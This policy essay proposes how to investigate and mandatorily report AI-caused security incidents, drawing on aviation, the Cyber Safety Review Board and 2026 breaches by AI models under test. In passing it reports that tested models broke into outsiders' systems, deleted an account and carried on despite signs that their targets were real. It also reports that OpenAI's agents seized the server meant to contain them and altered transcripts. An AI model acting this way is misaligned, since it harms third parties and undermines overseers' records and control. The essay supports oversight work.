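Evaluators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) dates their open letter denying misconduct to 8 October.

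OpenAI replied the next day that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job and that the company had given him no further details. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

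Some of these claims are compatible. An employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still send it something he shouldn't, and a company can enforce a genuine rule selectively against people who annoy it. Outsiders can't tell which happened here without the messages, the policy and some idea of how OpenAI had treated similar cases. The public accounts also don't establish whether the disputed communication was related to the Hugging Face investigation.

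The researchers warned that the company's handling of the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. That could be true even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, because other employees don't know what they were allowed to share either. OpenAI could reduce that fear by publishing what staff may share with assessors and letting an outsider review any dismissal that involves an assessor.

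### A public board that got a correction

The US government had a body that might have investigated the 2026 breaches. The Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022, on President Biden's orders, to study major cyber incidents. Its members came from government and private companies, and it couldn't compel anyone to cooperate. Biden had directed the board to review the events around SolarWinds first, but the department had it examine a flaw in the widely used software Log4j instead.

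The board's best-known report, published in April 2024, concerned a breach of email that Microsoft hosted for its customers. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a Microsoft signing key to forge the login credentials that gave access to customers' mailboxes. They read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone.

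On 6 September 2023 Microsoft published an explanation of how the hackers had probably got the key. It said that a system had crashed in 2021 and left a copy of its memory containing the key, and that staff had moved this copy to a less protected network. Microsoft later realised it had no evidence that the key had been in the copy, and told the board so in November. It did not correct the public explanation until 12 March 2024, six months after publishing it, and only after the board had repeatedly asked about its plans to do so.

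The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul. But it couldn't establish how the hackers got the key, because Microsoft didn't know either. A hired firm could have found the same error, but it would have needed its client's permission to tell anyone.

Microsoft cooperated even though no law required it to. It sells a great deal to the federal government and had good reason to keep it happy. A small evaluation vendor might feel less pressure. Using industry experts also creates conflicts of interest. Google competes with Microsoft, and the board's deputy chair was Heather Adkins of Google, who later explained Gemini's breaches to the press. Another member served as acting deputy chair for the Microsoft review.

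In January 2025, at the start of the Trump administration, the department dismissed everyone serving on its advisory committees, including this board, citing misuse of resources. The board never finished its investigation of how another group of Chinese hackers got into American telephone companies. It is not known to have published any report since.

### Should investigators avoid blame?

The cyber board's founders took the idea from aviation. Under international rules, the sole objective of an air accident investigation is to prevent future accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can issue subpoenas, and it publishes what it considers the probable cause. People suing for damages can't use its final report as evidence, but they can generally use the factual records its investigators collected.

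The NTSB also invites companies with relevant expertise, such as the airline and the aircraft's manufacturer, to take part. In return, the companies must leave public statements about the investigation to the board. In June 2024 the board punished Boeing for telling reporters about the investigation of a panel that had blown off an airliner. Boeing remained a participant but lost access to the information the investigation produced. Under a similar rule, four labs and their vendor would have had to wait for an investigator's findings before publicly explaining why their models had attacked strangers.

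The separation encourages people to admit mistakes, and it would suit questions such as why a test network was online or why a model continued despite signs that its target was real. Irregular's staff might speak more freely about the "misunderstanding" with Anthropic if their answers couldn't be used to decide who paid for it.

No-blame investigation works in aviation partly because other institutions handle responsibility. A regulator can penalise the airline, and on international flights a treaty requires airlines to compensate injured passengers up to a set amount without proof of fault. The victim of an AI-caused breach has no comparable right to payment. It also starts with much less evidence than the lab, so keeping the whole investigation out of court would hurt it badly. The American compromise seems the right one to copy. A court could see the transcripts, logs and test settings,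 but the investigator's conclusion about causes would stay out of the damages case.

Aviation investigators can usually assume that a crash was an accident, and the FBI takes over when the evidence points to a deliberate act. It is riskier to assume that a breach was an accident. Hugging Face's staff couldn't tell at first whether they were dealing with a criminal or a laboratory accident. An investigator of AI incidents would therefore need a rule for handing a case to the police.

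### The records that have to survive

Even an investigator with every legal power can't recover a deleted log. Microsoft couldn't confirm how its key had left its network, partly because it no longer had the relevant logs. The State Department had noticed the intrusion because it paid for more detailed logs than many other customers had. The cockpit recorder on the airliner that lost a panel in 2024 kept only two hours of sound, and it recorded over the accident before anyone switched it off.

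Companies need to keep logs for a long time because even the company whose AI caused a breach may take months to notice it. Anthropic discovered in August a breach that its AI had caused in January. If a vendor deletes network logs after 90 days (an invented figure), its record of a January breach is gone by the end of April. American companies have to preserve evidence once they can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, and if a company destroys electronic records on purpose, a federal court can presume they were unfavorable to it. But a company that doesn't know about a breach can lawfully delete the evidence on its usual schedule.

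Investigators need transcripts first, because these connect a model's commands with the instructions it received. They also need tool logs, which record the programs an agent used, and network logs from equipment the agent can't control. OpenAI's agents altered parts of some transcripts, and an independent record of the traffic would help investigators identify which parts.

All of these records need accurate timestamps on the same clock. If clock 1 may be wrong by up to $e_1$ seconds and clock 2 by up to $e_2$, an investigator can be sure of the order of two events only when

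$$|t_1 - t_2| > e_1 + e_2$$

where $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the recorded times. If each clock may be off by 20 seconds, events less than 40 seconds apart could have happened in either order. The actions that Hugging Face recovered from 11 July average one every 11 seconds, so that error covers three or four of them. Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct some timestamps and warned of small errors. Such errors hardly affect a chart of hourly activity, but they could matter a good deal if the question is whether an agent copied a database before or after a warning appeared.

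Test configurations are easy to lose because whoever repairs a wrong setting also overwrites the evidence of it. An investigator would want dated copies of the firewall rules, the prompt and the written test specification.

Finally, somebody has to connect the agent to its operator. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan, Carson Ezell and colleagues proposed *agent identifiers*, labels that show anyone dealing with an agent that it is an AI agent, and which one. A label could work like a car's number plate. The victim could report the number without learning the customer's name, and the model's host could match it to the customer. This would protect the privacy of people who use agents lawfully.

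An intruder can easily omit such a label, and an agent that takes over another computer may drop it by accident. It would be more reliable for a vendor to send all its test traffic through internet addresses publicly registered in its name. The owner of the namesake company's website could then have looked up the address in the server log and called Irregular. But a registered address wouldn't have identified OpenAI to Hugging Face, because the agents attacked from a stranger's application at Modal.

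## How should a mandatory AI incident report be designed?

An investigation of an AI-caused breach usually begins with a report from one of the parties. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body for AI labs, defines incident reporting as formally notifying a designated public authority that a qualifying incident has occurred, as distinct from the less formal, ongoing exchange of information between labs and governments. No single party to the 2026 breaches could have written a complete notice, yet the main bills in Congress would require only the lab to report.

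### What people have proposed

Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares nine American industries that already report accidents, from nuclear power to pesticides. It identifies seven choices in designing a reporting system: its goal, who sends and receives the reports, what type of incident they cover, how close to harm an event must come, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters can stay anonymous, and what happens after a report arrives.

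The goal of a reporting system affects most of its other design choices. A system can help an industry learn or hold somebody accountable, and Wei and Heim found that few do both. People report their own mistakes more readily to an office that can't fine them, but it also can't fine those who deserve it. Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need a separate system for each purpose.

Besides sorting causes, Ezell and colleagues list what a report on an AI agent should contain: the exact model and system version, the tools the agent could use, and its activity log with personal details removed. Developers and deployers would keep other records for investigators: complete inputs and outputs, changes to the model and the software around it, and the state of each tool before and after the agent used it. They cite Anthropic's default of keeping customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days as an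 example of existing practice, but that would be far too short for a breach that takes seven months to find. Their list also has little on the network around the agent, where the problems in the Irregular breaches began.

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined which incidents a system would pick up. They wrote eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response:

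- whether AI was a cause
- whether the incident is within scope
- whether it belongs to a short list of emergencies
- whether it shares a root cause with earlier incidents
- what harm it did, and how severe
- whether it is spreading across borders
- whether the damage is permanent
- whether it was a revealing near miss

They then applied the criteria to ten incidents. Five qualified for escalation, two for an alert, and three for neither. The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events such as the 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude. Two features would have suited the events of summer 2026. A developer's loss of control over a model counts as an emergency even if nobody has confirmed any harm, and assessors can group small incidents that share a cause. The test was modest, since the team was testing its own criteria on only ten cases, and none involved a lab's test that had leaked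 onto the internet. The first criterion could also be hard to meet, because a victim with poor logs may be unable to show that AI was involved.

The breaches prompted further proposals. On 4 August, the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) announced a draft by Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and others for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Members would confidentially report break-ins and some near misses, and the exchange would look for recurring failures. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), membership would be open to AI developers, companies that deploy models, cloud providers, researchers and others. Membership would be voluntary, and Cybersecurity Dive noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic belongs to the alliance behind SAFE.

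Hugging Face's chief executive wants AI firms to be required to disclose cyberattacks by agents, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face’s CEO wants AI firms forced to disclose agent hacks*. His proposal focuses on the agents' own records. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argued that reporting laws should apply before mass harm occurs and should cover unreleased models.

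Two bills in the US House of Representatives would create a federal duty to report AI incidents. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) dates that bill's introduction to 25 June, before the Hugging Face breach. The text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is dated 22 July, the day after OpenAI's admission. Neither is known to have passed. A third bill, summarised in House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, would set up a voluntary programme and a national database of AI flaws. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House's plan for overseeing the most powerful models had no process for public incident reporting in the version officials showed companies in early August.

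| Proposal | Who would report | First deadline | What it offers when several parties know about one event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and Heim | Companies, their staff, users, victims and others | Shortly after discovery, for severe incidents | The fullest discussion, but no method for joining accounts of one AI incident |
| Ezell and colleagues | Anyone; developers and deployers add their records | None | Developers and deployers can supplement somebody else's report |
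| Gomez and colleagues | Mainly developers | None | A way to group related incidents |
| SAFE | Members across the industry | Four business days | Joint analysis, among those who join |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Developers of models the government designates | Seven days | Nothing |
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers; the public may also report | 72 hours | A channel that a vendor or victim could use |

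None of these proposals expressly requires an evaluation vendor to report.

### One reporter or several?

The main reasons for having a single lead reporter are practical. The authority knows whom to call, and the lab, vendor and victim don't each have to pay lawyers to describe the same incident. The lab is the obvious candidate because it usually has the transcripts and the most money. But a lab can report only what it knows. If the four labs had each reported the Irregular breaches alone, the authority would have received four reports from four competitors, and would have seen the connection only if each had named its vendor.

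Wei and Heim's best evidence for collecting reports from several parties comes from collisions between aircraft and wildlife, where a second report is useful even though the events are simple. Air traffic staff supplied 7 per cent of the reports in the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) database and added details to another 7 per cent that others had already filed.

American rules on medical devices already require more than one party to report incidents. A hospital that learns that a device may have contributed to a patient's death must tell both the Food and Drug Administration and the manufacturer, usually within ten working days. The manufacturer then has to file its own report. But Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers send about 90 per cent of the reports in the agency's main database. Hospitals may have fewer events to report, or they may often fail to report them,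 so requiring several parties to report won't guarantee several accounts of the same event.

It seems right to require each party that controlled part of the system to report on that part. A vendor would describe its network, and a lab would describe its model and prompts. The party that discovers the breach would file first and name the others. The lab could coordinate the reports by default, but it shouldn't write the vendor's answers. Victims should be allowed but not required to add a report, since they may already owe notices under data breach laws.

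This arrangement would also limit the burden on small vendors. A vendor with 30 staff wouldn't need to hire anyone to state whether its firewall was open. It could have longer than a large lab to analyse why, but not to give the first warning, because as many models can get out through a small vendor's network as through a large one's.

Duplicate filings are a more serious objection. Wei and Heim cite a count of at least 45 federal cyber reporting requirements, which are run by 22 agencies and sometimes overlap. One remedy is to let people file every report in one place. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center takes reports of spills, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and passes each to the agency that needs it. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) apply the same idea to AI in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*. Their FLARE-AI system is meant to send one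 person's report to every organisation that needs it, but in July it was still a demonstration and delivered reports to only a few of them.

### A shared number and three counts

Several reports on one event are confusing unless somebody connects them. The authority could issue an *incident number* each time one lab's models breach one organisation, and a separate *cause number* for each underlying failure. Every party would quote both numbers in its report. The standard report form for medical devices already has spaces for the hospital's report number and the manufacturer's.

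With two kinds of number, nobody would have to choose between counting causes and counting victims. Let $M_{ij}$ be 1 if lab $i$'s models entered organisation $j$, and 0 otherwise. The number of incidents $P$ and the number of distinct victims $N$ are then

$$P = \sum_{i,j} M_{ij}, \qquad N = \sum_j \max_i M_{ij}$$

For the Irregular breaches, $P$ is nine. If three labs' models entered the namesake company, that company adds three to $P$ and one to $N$. No lab can work out $N$ alone because it doesn't know the names on its competitors' lists, but an authority that received all the names in confidence could do so quickly. The report also needs one field for the number of runs and another for the total number of times anyone ran the same test, because nobody can calculate a rate without both.

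Somebody has to decide which incidents share a cause, and they may decide too early. SolarWinds treated one campaign as two unrelated cases, and Irregular described several breaches as one issue. Cause numbers should therefore be provisional, with a public history of when the authority split or merged them. CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, has long had rules for splitting and merging its entries. Financial regulation is a precedent for grouping incidents by cause. Gomez and colleagues point out that EU rules require banks and other firms to add up related computer incidents that share a root cause.

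A cause number could also trigger a search. When a vendor reports a failure in its test network, each of its clients would have to check its own transcripts by a fixed date and report the result, even if it found nothing. The other labs learned of their breaches involving Irregular only because Anthropic decided to look and then warned the vendor.

The links weaken confidentiality, because a small vendor's clients can easily guess which competitors share their cause number. That loss seems small when the alternative is that a competitor's model keeps breaking into strangers' systems.

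### When the clock starts

The deadline for reporting an incident can run from its discovery or from a finding that it was serious. The second option spares the authority many trivial reports and gives staff time to understand the incident, but it lets the company decide when its own deadline begins. Google concluded that Gemini had stopped itself appropriately and that the breaches needed no public announcement. A company that reasons this way may never classify the incident as serious, in which case its deadline would never begin.

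Both bills use an earlier starting point. The AI Incident Reporting Act gives a developer seven days from when it knows or reasonably believes that something reportable has occurred, and the FRONTIER Act gives 72 hours from when it learns enough to form a reasonable belief. The table applies those periods, and SAFE's four business days, to the dates on which three labs learned of breaches at Irregular. It treats each breach as covered by every rule and counts SAFE's period from discovery as well.

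| Lab | Learned of it | 72 hours | Four business days | Seven days | Told the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | 31 July | 30 July |
| OpenAI | 29 July | 1 August | 4 August | 5 August | 4 August |
| Google | By about 31 July | 3 August | 6 August | 7 August | 18 September |

Anthropic and OpenAI each published on the day that SAFE would have required a first, confidential report, so SAFE's deadline of four business days is evidently feasible for a large lab.

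A reporting deadline that starts early needs a trigger that staff can recognise without a lawyer. The simplest trigger is that a model entered a real system without the system owner's permission. It would apply regardless of what anyone intended or how the model interpreted its situation. SAFE's draft states that "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", and it also rejects the excuse that the model treated its environment as simulated.

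Vague rules about what triggers a report make it easier for companies to avoid reporting. Wei and Heim describe carmakers that exploited unclear rules on reporting defects, including one that denied a problem it later recalled cars to fix. Exemptions can be just as harmful. Some American states exempted encrypted data from their breach laws, and companies then did not report breaches even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent in states that closed this gap, according to research by Aniket Kesari that Wei and Heim cite.

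An exemption in the AI Incident Reporting Act could cause a similar problem. It excludes behaviour that a developer brought about solely through an evaluation designed to produce it, if the model isn't in production and the behaviour doesn't indicate how it would behave in production. A lab could argue that this covers a breach during a hacking test, because the test was designed to produce hacking. The better interpretation is that the exemption doesn't apply, because the test wasn't designed to produce attacks on outsiders, but clearer wording would help avoid the dispute.

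It is harder to decide which near misses must be reported. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1 per cent did major harm. A duty to report every near miss could therefore produce a hundred or more reports for each serious case. It seems better to make reporting voluntary for most near misses but mandatory when an agent takes control of the barrier meant to contain it, as OpenAI's agents did with the package server before 5 July. The FRONTIER Act would arguably cover such a case, because it counts loss of control of a model as an incident even if nobody is hurt.

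A fast report would not by itself have protected Hugging Face. A report due 72 hours after 5 July could have arrived as late as 8 July, the day the agents got back onto the internet, and no authority would have read it and acted within hours. Arnold and Llerena suggest asking the company when it plans to restart testing and what it will change first. If OpenAI could not have restarted until it had answered in writing, somebody would at least have had to explain why the same server was now safe.

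### Telling the victim first

The victim should learn of the breach before the public does, and usually before the authority, because it can change passwords, save logs before they expire and warn its own customers, and nobody else can do most of this for it. SAFE's members would notify affected organisations as soon as possible. Cybersecurity Dive reported a 72-hour limit for telling customers about a credible data exposure, but that limit would not cover the owner of the namesake company's website, who was not a customer of any company involved.

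A useful notice would give the times of the intrusion, the addresses it came from, what the model read, copied or changed, and a person to call. It would also give the incident number, so that an owner who heard from several labs could tell whether they were describing the same break-in. Each lab would have to state who sent the notice and when, rather than only that third parties "were notified".

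Warning the victim immediately and in detail isn't always possible or desirable. A detailed warning starts the victim's own legal deadlines, perhaps before it has found a lawyer. Some victims are hard to reach, as Anthropic found in July, though it wrote in its September assessment that it had notified everyone affected. In a deliberate attack, the police may also want silence for a few days. Requiring the warning within 24 hours of identifying the victim, with exceptions for the police, seems reasonable. The report to the authority shouldn't wait for the victim to reply, and the authority may have a contact there who will respond.

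### Early reports and corrections

Arnold and Llerena propose a simple notice first and a thorough report once the company has dealt with the incident. Aviation works in much the same way. International rules call for a preliminary report on an air accident within 30 days and a final report within a year if possible. American investigators generally limit the preliminary report to facts and wait until the final report to give the probable cause.

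An early report is most likely to mislead readers about blame. Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's "misunderstanding" explanation on 30 July, and a day later Fortune (2026) described a misconfiguration by Irregular. Anthropic's post had mentioned both, so the Fortune article wasn't careless, but it attributed the failure to Irregular alone when two parties might have been responsible.

It would help if the form recorded who *controlled* each part of the system and left out who was at fault, which usually takes much longer to establish. The reporter could also mark every claim as confirmed, assessed, unknown or corrected. In July, Anthropic could have marked two claims separately: that its models wrote that the targets belonged to the exercise (confirmed), and that the models attacked for this reason (assessed). When the explanation failed, only the second entry would have needed correcting.

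Cautious lawyers might mark everything "unknown". To discourage this, the form could require each "unknown" to include the name of whoever holds the relevant record and a date for the next answer. With an entry such as "unknown, Irregular has the firewall log, 14 August", the authority would know where to look.

The law should also require companies to correct errors in their reports. The AI Incident Reporting Act would oblige the government to require further reports as new material information emerged. The FRONTIER Act provides a way to amend a report "as necessary" but does not specify who decides. A fixed deadline would be better, perhaps ten days from finding the error, given that Microsoft took six months to correct its public account of a stolen key. The correction should appear wherever the original did, with the old wording still visible. Companies will object that this punishes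 those that keep investigating, but penalizing only late corrections, and not early errors, would reduce that problem.

### What the public should see

The report needs a full, confidential version for the authority and a shorter one for the public. The full version would contain information that nobody should publish, such as the victim's name, its security weaknesses and the personal details in a transcript. It could also describe a flaw that a supplier hasn't repaired, which is why OpenAI had a good reason to wait before naming JFrog's software.

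Companies might use the confidential version to hide whatever embarrasses them. To prevent this, the law could list the fields that always become public: the parties, the dates, the three counts, the categories of data involved, who told the victims, and any corrections. If a company withheld one of these to protect an unrepaired flaw, it would have to say so in the public version and give a release date. Security researchers often give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. SAFE's members would publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days, but only "when appropriate", and they could use that condition to justify almost any delay.

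Arnold and Llerena add that confidential reports are wasted if the office that receives them can't act on them. They want officials to share reports with other agencies and to warn companies that use the same vulnerable software.

### Would companies stop looking?

The strongest objection is that companies will search less carefully if their findings can be used against them. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, the policy analyst Adam Thierer warned that reporting could lead to litigation. Jeanmarie of the Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, replied that a company that reports and learns from incidents can show a court that it acted reasonably. Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger probably depends on what the company expects to find.

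People who favour protection usually point to aviation. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching an airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. The Aviation Safety Reporting System grew out of this.

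The FAA set the system up in 1975, but pilots didn't trust the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA soon took over handling the reports. A pilot sends NASA a form with a detachable strip that carries his name. An analyst may call him to ask questions, then returns the strip and keeps no copy of the name. If he reported within ten days and the FAA later finds that he broke a rule by accident, it generally waives the penalty. Wei and Heim count more than two million reports since 1975 and credit the system with revealing hazards that no other source had.

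NASA's protection for people who file reports doesn't cover accidents or crimes. If a report describes one, NASA passes it to the authorities with the reporter's name attached, and airlines must report accidents separately. An AI model that breaks into a real company and deletes a user's account has caused the equivalent of an accident. NASA's system suits the earlier stage, when an engineer notices that a test machine can reach the internet but nothing has happened yet.

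The aviation system may not transfer easily even there. When American railways copied it, again with NASA in charge, only 23 of about 800 companies took part, and some of those later left. Wei and Heim doubt that AI would do much better, because labs compete hard and guard their technical secrets. SAFE follows the aviation model but has no formal legal protection for companies that report. An Nvidia executive told Axios there had been very little pushback.

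The AI Incident Reporting Act would go much further than NASA's system in protecting companies. Nobody could use a developer's report as evidence against it, and no federal, state or local government could use the information in it to regulate the developer or take enforcement action, except to enforce the reporting duty itself or respond to dangers. They could still use facts they obtained independently. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72 per cent of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't demand the reports. This is some evidence that protection encourages reporting, but it is weaker evidence about companies because the survey asked individual doctors what they expected to do.

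The bill's protection seems too broad for a break-in, because the victim may need the report to prove its case. The American compromise on air accidents would work here too. Courts could admit the report's times, settings and counts, but not the company's analysis of why it failed.

There is also some evidence that compulsory reports make companies more careful. Kesari found that identity theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1 per cent where states required companies to report breaches to the attorney general. He couldn't observe the companies' precautions, but the drop would be surprising if companies had generally started looking less for breaches.

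If the reporting deadline starts when a company learns of an incident, the company can avoid missing it by not looking. American health law addresses this by also counting what a company would have known with reasonable diligence, and the compulsory search after a cause number would address it more precisely. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that if a law bases duties on the findings of a risk assessment but sets no minimum standard for the assessment, companies have a reason to do a poor one. McGregor suggests that governments begin with security incidents, where officials and companies already have decades of practice in sharing bad news. The Irregular breaches would count as security incidents.

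### The Irregular incidents on one form

The form below uses public accounts up to early December 2026. "Confirmed" means the party with the relevant record has stated the fact, and "assessed" means someone has inferred it.

| Field | Answer | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | Nine: Anthropic four, Google three, OpenAI one, Meta one | Confirmed |
| Distinct organisations entered | Between four and nine, probably six or seven | Assessed |
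| Runs that ended in a breach | Anthropic seven; no figures from the others | Confirmed for Anthropic; otherwise unknown |
| Total runs of the same tests | No figure | Unknown |
| Control of the network | Irregular | Confirmed |
| Internet access in the written test specification | No answer | Unknown |
| Number of root causes | One (Irregular); several routes out (Anthropic's findings) | Assessed |
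| Limits in the prompts | None on scope in Anthropic's four; no answer for the others | Confirmed for Anthropic; otherwise unknown |
| Duty to monitor the runs | No answer | Unknown |
| Data taken or changed | Anthropic: email addresses, chats and one deleted account, among other things; Google: reportedly nothing taken | Confirmed for Anthropic; assessed for Google |
| Notices to victims | Anthropic wrote to its first three on 27 July; Google's are undated; OpenAI and Irregular name no sender | Partly confirmed |
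| Why the models continued | First a false belief, later biased reasoning and recklessness (Anthropic) | Corrected; now assessed |

Several public disputes would have ended early if the parties had filed this report in August. The authority would have known by about 7 August that Google was involved. It could have compared the victims' names and counted them exactly, instead of relying on a range of four to nine. The owner of the namesake website would have known which labs' models had been inside it.

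The written test specification would probably show whether "misunderstanding" or "misconfiguration" was more accurate, and might show who chose the targets. BTW Media reported that Anthropic set them, while Irregular accepted blame for failing to check the fictional company's name. Both could be true if one company wrote the scenario and the other approved it.

The form wouldn't explain why the models carried on. Anthropic needed weeks of experiments to revise its first answer, and the other three labs haven't published comparable work. The form also wouldn't settle whether the breaches were one issue or several, which depends partly on how finely the causes are divided, but readers could at least see the routes listed side by side. It couldn't reveal an agreement the companies made only in conversation or an intrusion nobody had found, and it wouldn't settle who should pay.

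Most of the unanswered fields could be filled in without experiments. OpenAI, Meta and Google could count how many of their own runs involved a breach, and Irregular could count how often it ran each scenario. Each lab could also check whether its contract with Irregular assigns the job of watching the runs.
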